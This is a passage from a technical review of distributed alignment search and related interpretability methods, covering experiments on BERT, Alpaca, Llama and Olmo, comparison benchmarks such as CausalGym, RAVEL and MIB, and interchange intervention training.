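With enough freedom, DAS might find a way to produce the predicted outputs even in a network that doesn't implement the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues tested this by running DAS on networks with random weights, which score 50% on the equality task. They kept the size of the objects' vectors fixed and varied the number of hidden neurons, expecting larger networks to contain more accidental structure that DAS could use.

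DAS couldn't raise IIA above chance in small random networks, and it gained about 5% in oversized ones. Geiger and colleagues take this as a sign that DAS can't build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The evidence supports them for these networks, since a trained network reached an IIA of 1.00, far above any random one. But the gain appeared in the larger networks, as they had predicted, so the result may not hold for networks thousands of times larger. Restricting DAS to rotations also matters, since *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports over 80% IIA on random networks in the same task with its most complex non-linear maps.

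### Words and negation in BERT

For their other experiment, Geiger and colleagues used Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a set of sentence pairs that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The people are not playing sitars" doesn't entail "The people are not playing instruments", since they might be playing drums. The proposed algorithm has two true-or-false variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the first sentence's word entails the second's. The algorithm's answer is the value of the second variable, reversed if there is a negation.

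The researchers fine-tuned BERT until it solved the task perfectly, then searched for the two variables in the vector of the special token BERT uses for classification. Rotating all the token vectors together would have needed about 15 billion parameters. At layer 9, IIA reached 1.00 with 256 of the 768 coordinates for each variable, and 0.96 with 64 each. The best score was 0.67 at layer 7 and 0.92 at layer 11.

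The comparison with brute-force search on MoNLI is not usable as evidence, because all nine brute-force values match those in the equality results to the second decimal, almost certainly through a copying error. The localist alignments, whose values differ between the two tables, scored between 0.47 and 0.51 on MoNLI.

The values in both results tables also come from training data, the pairs DAS used to learn the rotation. This is a minor worry for the equality task, because the researchers trained a 32 × 32 matrix, which has 1,024 entries, on 640,000 pairs. For BERT, the matrix has about 590,000 entries and there were only 24,000 training pairs for the two-variable algorithm, so a rotation could fit some of them by chance. The headline 1.00 is a training score, though the researchers also set aside 1,920 pairs for testing, and their appendix plots accuracy on seen and unseen examples during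 training.

As in the equality experiment, the researchers trained a second rotation within the entailment subspace, this time to find the identity of a single word. Unlike the earlier one, this rotation succeeded, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They conclude that what looked like an entailment relation was a "data structure" containing the identities of both words.

On this account, layer 9 stores "taxi" and "car", and later layers work out that one entails the other. Swapping both words also changes the relation that later layers compute from them, so the swap passes every test for the relation even though the network has not yet computed it at layer 9. The same ambiguity arose earlier with an activation that might have carried either France or Paris. A variable can therefore have an IIA of 1.00 at a point where the network stores only the inputs needed to compute it.

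The 0.97 may have a less interesting explanation, though. To get valid labels for the word test, Geiger and colleagues chose a new word that was broader or narrower than the word in the base's first sentence, and built source sentences around the new pair. Their description suggests that the source keeps the base's first word. If so, the source always contains the same relation that the swap should create in the base, so a subspace that held only the relation would also pass.

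A source with a different first word would distinguish the two explanations. For example, the base might pair "car" with "vehicle" and the source "minicab" with "taxi", both without negation. Swapping the relation should keep the answer as "entails", because the second word is broader in both pairs, whereas swapping the identity of the second word should change the answer, because a car needn't be a taxi.

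### Learning the size of the subspace

In all these experiments, the researchers set $k$ by hand and tried a few values. To test every possible value for a vector of 1,024 numbers, they would have to run DAS 1,024 times. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns $k$ together with the rotation.

The difficulty is that gradient descent needs quantities that can change by tiny amounts, and a coordinate is either in the subspace or outside it. Boundless DAS therefore starts with a blurred boundary. After the rotation, it gives coordinate number $i$ a weight

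$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-\ell}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{u-i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\ell$ and $u$ are the lower and upper boundaries of the variable's coordinates, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The swap then mixes the two runs in proportion to the weights:

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big((1-m)\circ R\,h_b + m\circ R\,h_s\big),$$

with $\circ$ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate.

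The temperature $\beta$ controls how blurred the boundaries are. Suppose the boundaries are 0 and 100. At $\beta = 50$, where Wu and colleagues start training, coordinate 90 takes 47% of its value from the source and coordinate 110 takes 41%. Moving a boundary slightly changes every weight a little, so gradient descent can widen or narrow the subspace to reduce the loss. As training continues, they lower $\beta$ to 0.1, where coordinate 90 comes entirely from the source and coordinate 110 entirely from the base. For evaluation, they round every weight to 0 or 1, so the reported IIA comes from an ordinary swap.

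The variable's coordinates have to be next to each other, but this doesn't limit the search, because the rotation can put any direction at any position in the list. When there are two variables, Wu and colleagues give both the same number of coordinates for simplicity, which does limit the search.

They tested the method on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. In successful runs, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the coordinates, and IIA stayed stable as the subspace shrank. In unsuccessful runs, the boundary shrank to zero. The small final sizes suggest that the variables don't need much of the space, but the sizes aren't exact measurements because the loss has no term that rewards a smaller subspace. A direction that doesn't affect the output can therefore end up on either side of the boundary.

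With Boundless DAS, the researcher still has to choose the layer and the token position. Wu and colleagues ran it on Alpaca separately at seven of the model's 32 layers, and at each token from the first digit of the number in question to the end of the prompt.

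## What has the method found in large language models?

In the 2023 Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues gave the model a price and a bracket, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars, and asked it to say yes if the price fell inside the bracket and no otherwise. Alpaca got 85% right. The researchers wrote four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly and ran Boundless DAS on each.

| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA of a meaningless swap |
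|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the bracket | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The bracket itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Suppose the base price is 9.50, which is outside the bracket given earlier, and the source price is inside its own bracket. Both prices are above their lower bounds, so swapping the lower-bound check should leave the answer at "no". Swapping an activation that held the final answer would change it to "yes". Researchers can therefore use pairs like this to distinguish a check on one bound from the answer itself.

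The first algorithm is a coarser version of the second, so the two aren't really alternatives. The result is mainly evidence against the midpoint and bracket algorithms, and that evidence is weaker than the table suggests because Wu and colleagues searched only from the first digit of the price onwards. Alpaca processes the bracket before the price, so it could have stored a midpoint at those earlier tokens.

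The learned rotations were then tested on new prompts. A rotation learned with the bracket 5.49 to 8.49 reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.95 with the bracket 2.51 to 5.51. This is good evidence for an abstract check, because a direction that encoded "more than 5.49 dollars" would have failed. IIA was 0.83 both with irrelevant text before the instructions and with the answers changed to "True" and "False".

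The original scores would be hard to trust without these transfer tests. Boundless DAS scored up to 69% on a LLaMA model with random weights, about the same as always predicting the more common answer. The score for that alignment fell to 0% on every transfer test.

### Who believes what

By 2025, some of the same researchers were running interchange interventions on models ten times larger, often without DAS. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about short stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

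The algorithm Prakash and colleagues propose tags each character, object and drink as first or second. It stores Carla's tag and the cup's tag together with the tag of their drink. When the question comes, it uses "Carla" and "cup" to find the drink's tag ("second"), then uses that tag to fetch the word "coffee". The paper calls each of these retrievals a lookback.

To test the last step, they wrote a source story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, then copied the activation at its last token into the base run. If that activation already holds the word, the model should answer "tea". If it holds only the tag "first", the model should answer "beer", the first drink in the base story, although neither unaltered run gives that answer.

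Copying the activation from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying it from after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs. The model therefore seems to retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56. Measuring only movement towards the source's answer would have missed the earlier stage.

The same approach located the earlier steps. The tags for characters and objects are at the character and object tokens in layers 20 to 34, and at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38. Swapping the tags at the character and object tokens changed the answer only if the researchers also froze the activations at the drink tokens. This is expected under the algorithm, because without the freeze both copies of a tag change together and still match.

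Another version of the story adds a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla. Overwriting that sentence's activations in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did overwriting those of the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when both were overwritten together. Prakash and colleagues explain this with another lookback, in which a copy of a tag at the question has to match a copy of the same tag at the sentence.

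All of these were plain interchange interventions on whole activation vectors. The researchers also narrowed some of them to subspaces, using a learned mask that selects from a fixed set of directions rather than the rotation that DAS learns. The experiments used only stories the model answered correctly. Each story had only two drinks, and with so few options, position alone can look like a complete explanation.

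### Longer lists

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether position still explains retrieval in longer lists. A short version of their base prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the whole vector at the last token, from the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. Three hypotheses then predict three different outputs:

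- "jam", if the vector holds a position, since Ann is second in the source;
- "ale", if it holds the name in the question, since Ann loves ale in the base;
- "pie", if it holds a pointer to the source's answer.

In longer lists, with 20 groups of three items, position explained the output well at the beginning and end but only about 20% of the time for groups in the middle. Many of the other outputs in the middle came from neighbouring positions, as if the model encoded position only roughly. The name and the pointer compensated for this, in proportions that depended on which item the question asked for. The pattern appeared in nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

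To test whether the vector simply contained the word "pie", an alternative to the third hypothesis, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source's answer to "cod", which doesn't occur in the base. Copying the vector no longer produced the source's answer, which suggests that it held a pointer that had no target in the base. Copying the vector from one layer later did produce "cod".

They then combined the three mechanisms in one causal model and fitted its weights to the results of the swaps. This model predicts probabilities rather than a single answer, so instead of IIA they measured how similar its probabilities were to the language model's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The combined model scored 0.95, against 0.44 for a model that uses only an exact position.

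The older explanation is better than its score of 0.44 suggests. Giving every position the same probability scored higher, at 0.50, because the measure heavily penalizes a model that puts all its probability on one wrong position. An explanation based on position alone scores 0.69 to 0.84 if the position may be approximate. The 0.95 comes from one task in a 2-billion-parameter model. It measures agreement with averages over 150 swaps, not the rate of correct predictions on single prompts.

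### Adding months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) relies largely on DAS to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle in activation space, which suggests that the model might answer by moving six steps around that circle.

The researchers trained DAS to find three variables at the last token: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. For example, the base prompt might ask for two months after April and the source prompt for six months after October. Swapping the source's starting month into the base should change the answer to December, two months after October. They repeated this for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

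For months, weekdays and hours, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for both inputs was above 95% just before one part of layer 18. Immediately after it, IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and the answer became available instead. The model apparently combines the inputs there. But this doesn't show how, because moving around a circle and adding ordinary numbers predict the same results for all three variables.

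Feucht and colleagues separated the two explanations by swapping activations between tasks, within the subspaces DAS had found. When they copied the answer subspace from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. If it had gone around the circle, the subspace would have held 2, for February. Sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers, even though both mean March. Copying activations from "6 + 8 =" into a months prompt made the model answer "February".

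So Llama adds the numbers first and then converts the sum into a month. When it got a months question wrong, such as twenty months after October, the swap still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time, so in those cases the error probably came in the conversion. But the swap into addition prompts gave the expected sum in only just over 60% of cases, even counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

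Of these studies, this one best demonstrates DAS, because the researchers used it to find the relevant subspaces and then used those subspaces to test a further hypothesis.

### Three reasons for one pronoun

Trinley and colleagues show a different problem with DAS, which can find several variables that turn out not to be separate. Their prompts introduce a technician with the pronoun "they" and then a customer with the pronoun "she", after which the model must supply the technician's pronoun. It outputs "they" if it links the pronoun to the right person, "she" if it repeats the latest pronoun, and "he" if it relies on a stereotype.

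Trinley and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on six models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, looking for three mechanisms: correct linking, recency and stereotypes. They found a subspace for each mechanism in every model, with a best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) between 0.60 and 1.00. But in Qwen2.5-7B, all three mechanisms scored at least 0.82 on every dataset, including those meant to isolate a different mechanism. The researchers then froze each rotation and tested it on the other datasets. The subspaces for correct linking and stereotypes tended to succeed or fail together, while the recency subspace behaved differently.

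A combination of the three mechanisms accounted for 91–99.5% of the models' predictions. The researchers fitted this combination using plain patches, without any learned rotation. Their claim that the mechanisms are at different depths is harder to assess, because the paper gives conflicting layers for four of the six models.

### A search for the carry that failed

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used Boundless DAS but couldn't control the carry in addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Carrying ought to suit DAS well, because the algorithm is familiar, its variables are known at every step, and researchers can generate as many problems as they want. Olmo's developers publish versions of the model from successive stages of training. Dalton tested an early version, which had learned to imitate example answers, and the final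 one, which had also gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

The pairs were strict tests. For example, the base could be 2314 + 1523 = 3837, where nothing carries into the tens column, and the source 4128 + 3249 = 7377, where a 1 carries. Both answers end in 7, so the units digit can't be used to tell whether there was a carry. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change only the tens digit of the base's answer, making it 3847.

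Dalton trained on 1,024 pairs, used another 256 to choose the layer, location and random starting point, and tested the result on 64 new ones. The early version gave the predicted answer in one of the 64 pairs (1.6%), and the final version in eight (12.5%). In the early version, the swap also disturbed other digits in more than a third of cases. Plain patching, which replaced the activations of the eight tokens before the relevant column, never produced the complete predicted answer in 64 pairs.

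The 12.5% isn't directly comparable with Alpaca's 90%. Alpaca's task had two possible answers, and many swaps shouldn't have changed the answer, so a meaningless swap would score about 50%. A meaningless swap would score close to zero in Dalton's test, because every swap there should have changed exactly one digit. Even so, Dalton's intervention failed seven times out of eight, so it doesn't control the carry.

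There are several possible explanations, and the experiment can't decide between them.

DAS may have had too little training data. Olmo's activation vectors have 4,096 numbers, so a full rotation has 16.8 million entries, and 1,024 pairs are very few to learn it from. The learned subspaces took up about half the space, whereas those in successful runs on Alpaca shrank to 5–10%. That may mean the search never settled on anything specific. A high score on the training pairs would suggest that DAS had memorized them, but Dalton reports scores only for the tuning and held-out pairs.

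Olmo writes out its working, so after a researcher overwrites the carry in one place, the model can often still read it from its own text. Dalton found some evidence of this in another experiment. Blocking the final model's attention to the step that used a carry disrupted the answer little more than blocking a random step. Also blocking the preceding step, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the answer more than blocking a random pair. Prakash and colleagues had a similar difficulty, as changing one copy of a tag had no effect until they froze the other.

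Simple probes recovered the incoming carry in Olmo with 71–74% accuracy at the end of the prompt, against 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the written reasoning, accuracy was only 57–61%. Olmo may also add without working through columns. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama does this, representing sums with several repeating patterns that have periods such as 2, 5 and 10. If Olmo does something similar, it may not represent the carry as a separate variable.

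The failure shows that the subspaces and patches Dalton tested don't control the carry, even where a probe can partly detect it, but Olmo may still have a carry variable. As Wu and colleagues pointed out in 2023, Boundless DAS can miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly, and researchers can test only the algorithms they think of. A useful control would be to run the same search, with the same number of pairs, for something Olmo must represent at that point, such as a digit it is about to add. If that also failed, the problem would probably be the search.

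### Which models and which tasks

| Study | Models | Task | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Alpaca, 7B | Prices in a bracket | Boundless DAS | IIA 0.90 |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama-3-70B; also 14B and 405B models | Beliefs in stories | Plain interchange interventions, learned masks | Predicted word in all 80 pairs at the last step |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Nine models, 2B–72B | Retrieval from lists | Plain interchange interventions | Similarity 0.95 |
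| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Months, weekdays, hours | DAS, then swaps between tasks | IIA above 0.95 for the inputs |
| Trinley and colleagues | Six models, 1B–13B, for DAS | Pronouns | Boundless DAS, plain patches | IIA 0.60–1.00 |
| Dalton | Olmo-3-7B, two versions | Carrying | Boundless DAS, plain patches | 1.6% and 12.5% |

None of these six studies ran DAS on a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and their results on larger models all come from simpler interventions. Trinley and colleagues considered a full DAS search over layers computationally infeasible for models with 32 to 72 billion parameters. Part of the computation comes from learning a full rotation. The eight directions that Feucht and colleagues used for calendar months need only about 33,000 parameters, while a full rotation would need 16.8 million.

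The tasks are short and artificial, with answers of a word or a number, and researchers choose them partly to suit the method. Prakash and colleagues wrote their own stories because most existing tests of reasoning about beliefs were too hard for the models, and they needed to change one detail at a time without making the story incoherent. We can therefore learn little from these successes about how often the method would work on behaviours chosen for other reasons.

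Every model in the table has open weights. Outside researchers need open weights, or equivalent access, because the method involves reading and overwriting activations. A frontier lab could run the same experiments on its own models.

None of the six studies examines a safety-relevant behaviour in a frontier model. Prakash and colleagues hope that work like theirs will help detect deception from a model's internal activity, but their Llama model was answering questions about what fictional characters believe, not deceiving anyone. Trinley and colleagues studied gender stereotypes, which are closer to a practical harm, but DAS couldn't clearly separate the stereotype from the mechanism that gets the pronoun right.

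## Does it locate variables better than simpler methods do?

Since 2024, researchers have compared DAS with simpler methods on shared tasks, because a high DAS score alone doesn't show whether a simpler method would have found the same variable. DAS usually scores highest, but the size of its lead depends on how the methods are scored. In the earliest of these benchmarks, it scored below an ordinary probe once the researchers added a control.

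Simpler methods can compete with DAS because they also yield directions in activation space, which researchers can use for swaps in the same way. A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations, and the weights define a direction. A difference-in-means direction is the average activation for one class of inputs minus the average for another. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, without labels. Single neurons and SAE features also correspond to directions.

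### A control with arbitrary words

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven methods on 29 tasks, nearly all adapted from an existing set of English grammar tests. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Each method learned one direction from 400 examples for each layer and part of the sentence. The study then swapped activations along that direction in 100 new pairs. It used nine models from the open Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

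They scored each swap by how far it shifted the odds from the base's word to the source's, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose "is" is nine times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" is nine times as likely as "is" afterwards. The odds have changed by a factor of 81, which gives a score of 4.4. These are some of the results for the largest model:

| Method | Effect of the swap | Selectivity |
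|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the highest score in the first column. Its 9.95 means that the odds change by a factor of about 21,000, compared with 31 for the probe. But DAS is the only one of these methods that trains on the model's output, so it might find a direction that makes the model produce the right words even if the model doesn't represent the variable along that direction.

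To measure this, Arora and colleagues adapted the control task used for probes. They replaced the two correct words with "dog" and "give" and retrained each method. A model would not normally predict "dog" after a singular subject, so any success on the control task comes from the method. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on this control.

DAS did well on the control too. In the largest model, it had at least three quarters of its original effect with the arbitrary words. The probe was more selective than DAS in every model with 160 million parameters or more.

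However, the control can hardly penalize a probe. A probe is trained to separate singular from plural subjects without using the model's output, so it learns essentially the same direction whether the output words are "is" and "are" or "dog" and "give". The control shows that DAS's raw lead is inflated, as Arora and colleagues conclude, but it doesn't show that the probe's direction is closer than DAS's to the one the model uses.

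### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Each CausalGym task varies only one grammatical feature, but a model's representation of a city has to support answers about many attributes, such as its country, continent and language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether methods could change one attribute without changing the others. If the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt mentions Tokyo, swapping the continent should produce "Asia". If the base prompt is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as "French".

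The cause score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute as intended, and the isolation score is the share that leave other attributes unchanged. The final score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues used Llama2-7B and five kinds of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs. They tested each method on entities not in its training data and, separately, on new prompt wordings.

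| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 50, because it would preserve the other attributes but never change the target one. The PCA and SAE features did no better than that, and plain DAS did only slightly better.

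Part of the problem was how Huang and colleagues trained plain DAS. They used only swaps that should change the answer, so DAS had no reason to avoid a direction that changes the language along with the continent. Their multi-task version adds swaps that should leave the answer alone. For an attribute $A$ among a set of attributes $\mathcal{A}$, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{iso}}(A^*).$$

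Both terms are cross-entropy losses. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cause}}$, the correct answer is the source's value of $A$, and in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{iso}}$, it is the base's value of some other attribute. This version scored highest, with a subspace of only 4% of the dimensions.

Even multi-task DAS couldn't separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. The same pairs were hard for all five supervised methods, which suggests that Llama itself entangles them.

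Multi-task DAS always swaps at the last token of the entity's name. HyperDAS, built by Sun and colleagues, uses a second network to choose the token positions and adapt the subspace to each request. This network takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the target model's activations on both prompts. It selects which base token to overwrite with which source token, then reflects a fixed set of directions to produce a subspace for that attribute. With Llama3-8B, HyperDAS averaged 84.7 on RAVEL, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS, but needed about 2.4 times as much computation.

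A network this flexible could also get the right answer without locating the variable. If it had access to the question in the base prompt, it could leave the activations alone whenever that question was about the continent and the requested swap was for the country. Sun and colleagues therefore withhold the base prompt's question from the network. At test time, they also force it to pair each base token with at most one source token. Without a penalty for loose pairings during training, the network learned to copy one source token into many places in the base prompt.

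However, for city names of three tokens, HyperDAS usually reads the attribute from the last token of the source name but writes it to the second-to-last token of the base name. This is odd because, according to Sun and colleagues, if a concept has a location, reading and writing should intuitively happen in the same place. A version that treats both prompts alike averaged only 76.9, but most of that drop came from verbs. For cities, this version scored slightly higher than the original.

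### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

RAVEL put PCA and SAEs at a disadvantage because Huang and colleagues chose the features with a classifier. Like any probe, the classifier could pick features that carry information the model doesn't use. *MIB*, which Aaron Mueller, Geiger and 21 others published in 2025, removes this disadvantage. Its track for locating causal variables uses a learned mask to select neurons, principal components or SAE features, and trains the mask on the same counterfactual labels as DAS. The track therefore tests whether learning new directions works better than choosing from a fixed set of features.

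The track has five tasks and four open models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B. One task uses multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base prompt's options are labeled A to D and the fourth is right, while the source prompt's are labeled W to Z and the second is right. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model answer "B", and replacing the letter should make it answer "X".

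These are some of the IIA results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of the right option | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
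| City's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every row. Selected neurons come second, 5 to 11 points behind. SAE features do worse than selected neurons, even though researchers train SAEs to separate the concepts that individual neurons mix.

The best-layer scores for the letter aren't informative, because even swapping the whole vector scores 100. In the last layers, that swap replaces the answer for any pair of prompts. Position is a better test because replacing the whole answer gives the wrong letter. On position, DAS scores 91 at its best layer, while no other method scores above 74.

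DAS's lead is also less impressive on variables that are difficult for every method. The city task comes from RAVEL, and half of its swaps should leave the answer unchanged. An intervention that does nothing would again score about 50, so the best score for the country, 64, is only a modest success. *MIB* describes the carry results in Llama as "only faint signs of success". In Gemma-2-2B, DAS averaged 31 on the carry, slightly below the three masks, and *MIB* considers all these scores to be at chance. As with Dalton's result for Olmo, the models may not have a carry variable, or may encode it non-linearly.

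The remaining comparison uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". The score is the error in predicting how strongly the model prefers one name over the other, so lower is better. DAS and selected neurons were nearly tied on the subject's position (2.20 versus 2.22), and DAS was somewhat better on the subject's name (2.08 versus 2.35).

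### Newer entries

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on *MIB*'s leaderboard, which is open to anyone. Only one team entered the track for causal variables, and both of its methods extended DAS by adding non-linear functions during training. In Llama, the methods raised the average for a city's country from 58 to 70. The method the team ran on the position of the right option raised that average from 77 to 81, and the one it ran on the carry made no improvement. Arad and colleagues warn that such a method might itself learn the variable rather than find it in the model, and ask for more controls.

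A newer method does not need the counterfactual labels. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that DAS uses the stated algorithm only to calculate the right answer after each swap. With their method, the researcher instead lists the possible answers and specifies how a swap should change them. For multiple-choice questions, the researcher lists the option letters in order and specifies that the source's position replaces the base's. The training target then comes from the probabilities the frozen model gives those letters on the source prompt, even if the model's answer is wrong.

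With the same amount of data and training, this method performs about as well as supervised alignment on *MIB*. DAS's labels therefore matter less than they seem to. Both methods learn their directions from how swaps change the output, whereas PCA and SAEs fix theirs before any swaps. Muratore and Mathis's method still needs a hypothesis, though. To list the possible answers for the carry, for example, the researcher has to work out each sum with and without it.

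### Steering is a different test

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also found that SAEs do worse than simple methods, and *MIB* cites this as consistent with its own results. But *AxBench* doesn't test whether a method can locate a variable, and it doesn't include DAS.

AxBench tests methods on two tasks in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts per task, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In concept detection, a method has to recognize from the model's activations whether a text contains the concept. In steering, it has to make the model include the concept in its answer to an ordinary instruction. Another language model gives each steered answer separate ratings from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the instruction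 gets 0.

Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. Methods that use the model's activations, such as difference in means, were best at detection. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either. These results don't rank methods by how well they locate variables, because asking a model to mention a bridge can steer it without locating anything inside it. The comparison also doesn't use an algorithm to predict a particular answer, so a direction can steer well even if the model never normally uses it for the concept.

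*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly reverses the verdict on SAEs. With a supervised procedure for choosing and labeling features, SAEs score close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, on *AxBench*. This doesn't affect the ranking in *MIB*, which already used supervised masks to select SAE features.

### Is the comparison fair?

*MIB* acknowledges that DAS has an advantage because only DAS learns its directions with supervision from the algorithm. It therefore calls DAS a "skyline", a high standard for judging unsupervised methods. That seems reasonable, but DAS is not an upper limit, since competition entries have already beaten it on some tasks.

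Giving the other methods a supervised mask removes only part of this advantage. A mask over the neurons in one of Llama's vectors has 4,096 yes-or-no settings, while DAS can adjust 4,096 numbers for every direction it learns. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, and Huang and colleagues note that the larger this error is, the less faithful the method is to the model.

These benchmarks also don't measure whether SAEs can suggest concepts that researchers hadn't thought of. That omission doesn't matter to someone who already has a variable in mind and wants to find it, but DAS is unusable without a hypothesis to test.

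A more serious concern is that IIA is almost the same as DAS's training objective. Testing on new entities, new wordings and *MIB*'s private data guards against memorized training pairs, but not against a direction that gives the right answers by a route the model doesn't normally use. Sun and colleagues admit that training can reward powerful supervised methods for "hacking" evaluations in this way, which is why they restricted HyperDAS. Low scores are still informative, because a method that fails these swaps hasn't found the variable, but high scores need further checks.

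Geiger, Potts or both, who helped invent DAS, also helped write each of the four benchmarks. There is little sign that this biased the results in DAS's favor. DAS lost its lead under a control in a paper Potts co-wrote, and *MIB* has authors from about a dozen institutions. But DAS has had few outside challengers. Muratore and Mathis, at EPFL in Switzerland, matched supervised alignment without clearly beating it, and the only team that entered the competition's track for causal variables built on DAS.

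Repeating the "dog" and "give" control on *MIB*'s tasks would be more useful than another entry on the leaderboard, because we could then compare DAS's 77% for the position of the right option with its score when the answers are arbitrary.

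## Can a network be trained to follow a chosen algorithm?

When researchers fail to find a carry in Llama or Olmo, they can't tell whether the search failed or the model has no carry. They can avoid this problem by training a network to have the variable in a place they choose. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, by Geiger and others at Stanford, introduced a method for this called interchange intervention training (IIT). IIT trains the weights until the variable is in the chosen place, whereas DAS keeps the weights fixed and learns where the variable is.

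### One training step

The paper's example is another small network that should output "true" only when both inputs are true. It computes

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.50\,x_2, \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 - 1,$$

and a positive $y$ means "true". It gets all four possible inputs right. The algorithm has one variable for each input, and the researchers align the first with $h_1$ and the second with $h_2$. A training step then works as follows.

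1. Take (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source. In the algorithm, replace the base's first variable with the source's. Both variables are now true, so the answer is "true".
2. Run the network on both inputs. The source gives $h_1 = 0.45$ and the base gives $h_2 = 0.50$.
3. Copy the source's $h_1$ into the base run. The output is 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05, which means "false".
4. Adjust the weights slightly so that this output moves towards "true".

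In the paper, a single update raises the main weight in $h_1$ to 0.50 and the one in $h_2$ to 0.55, and makes small changes at the output. The same swap now gives 0.13, which means "true". Before the update, 6 of the 32 possible swaps gave the wrong answer, for an IIA of 81.25%, but now all 32 give the right one. Measuring ordinary accuracy couldn't have revealed the problem, because no input makes $h_1$ equal 0.45 while $h_2$ equals 0.50.

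The full loss adds up the errors over pairs of base $b$ and source $s$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{H}, b, s, V),\; \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}_\theta, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big).$$

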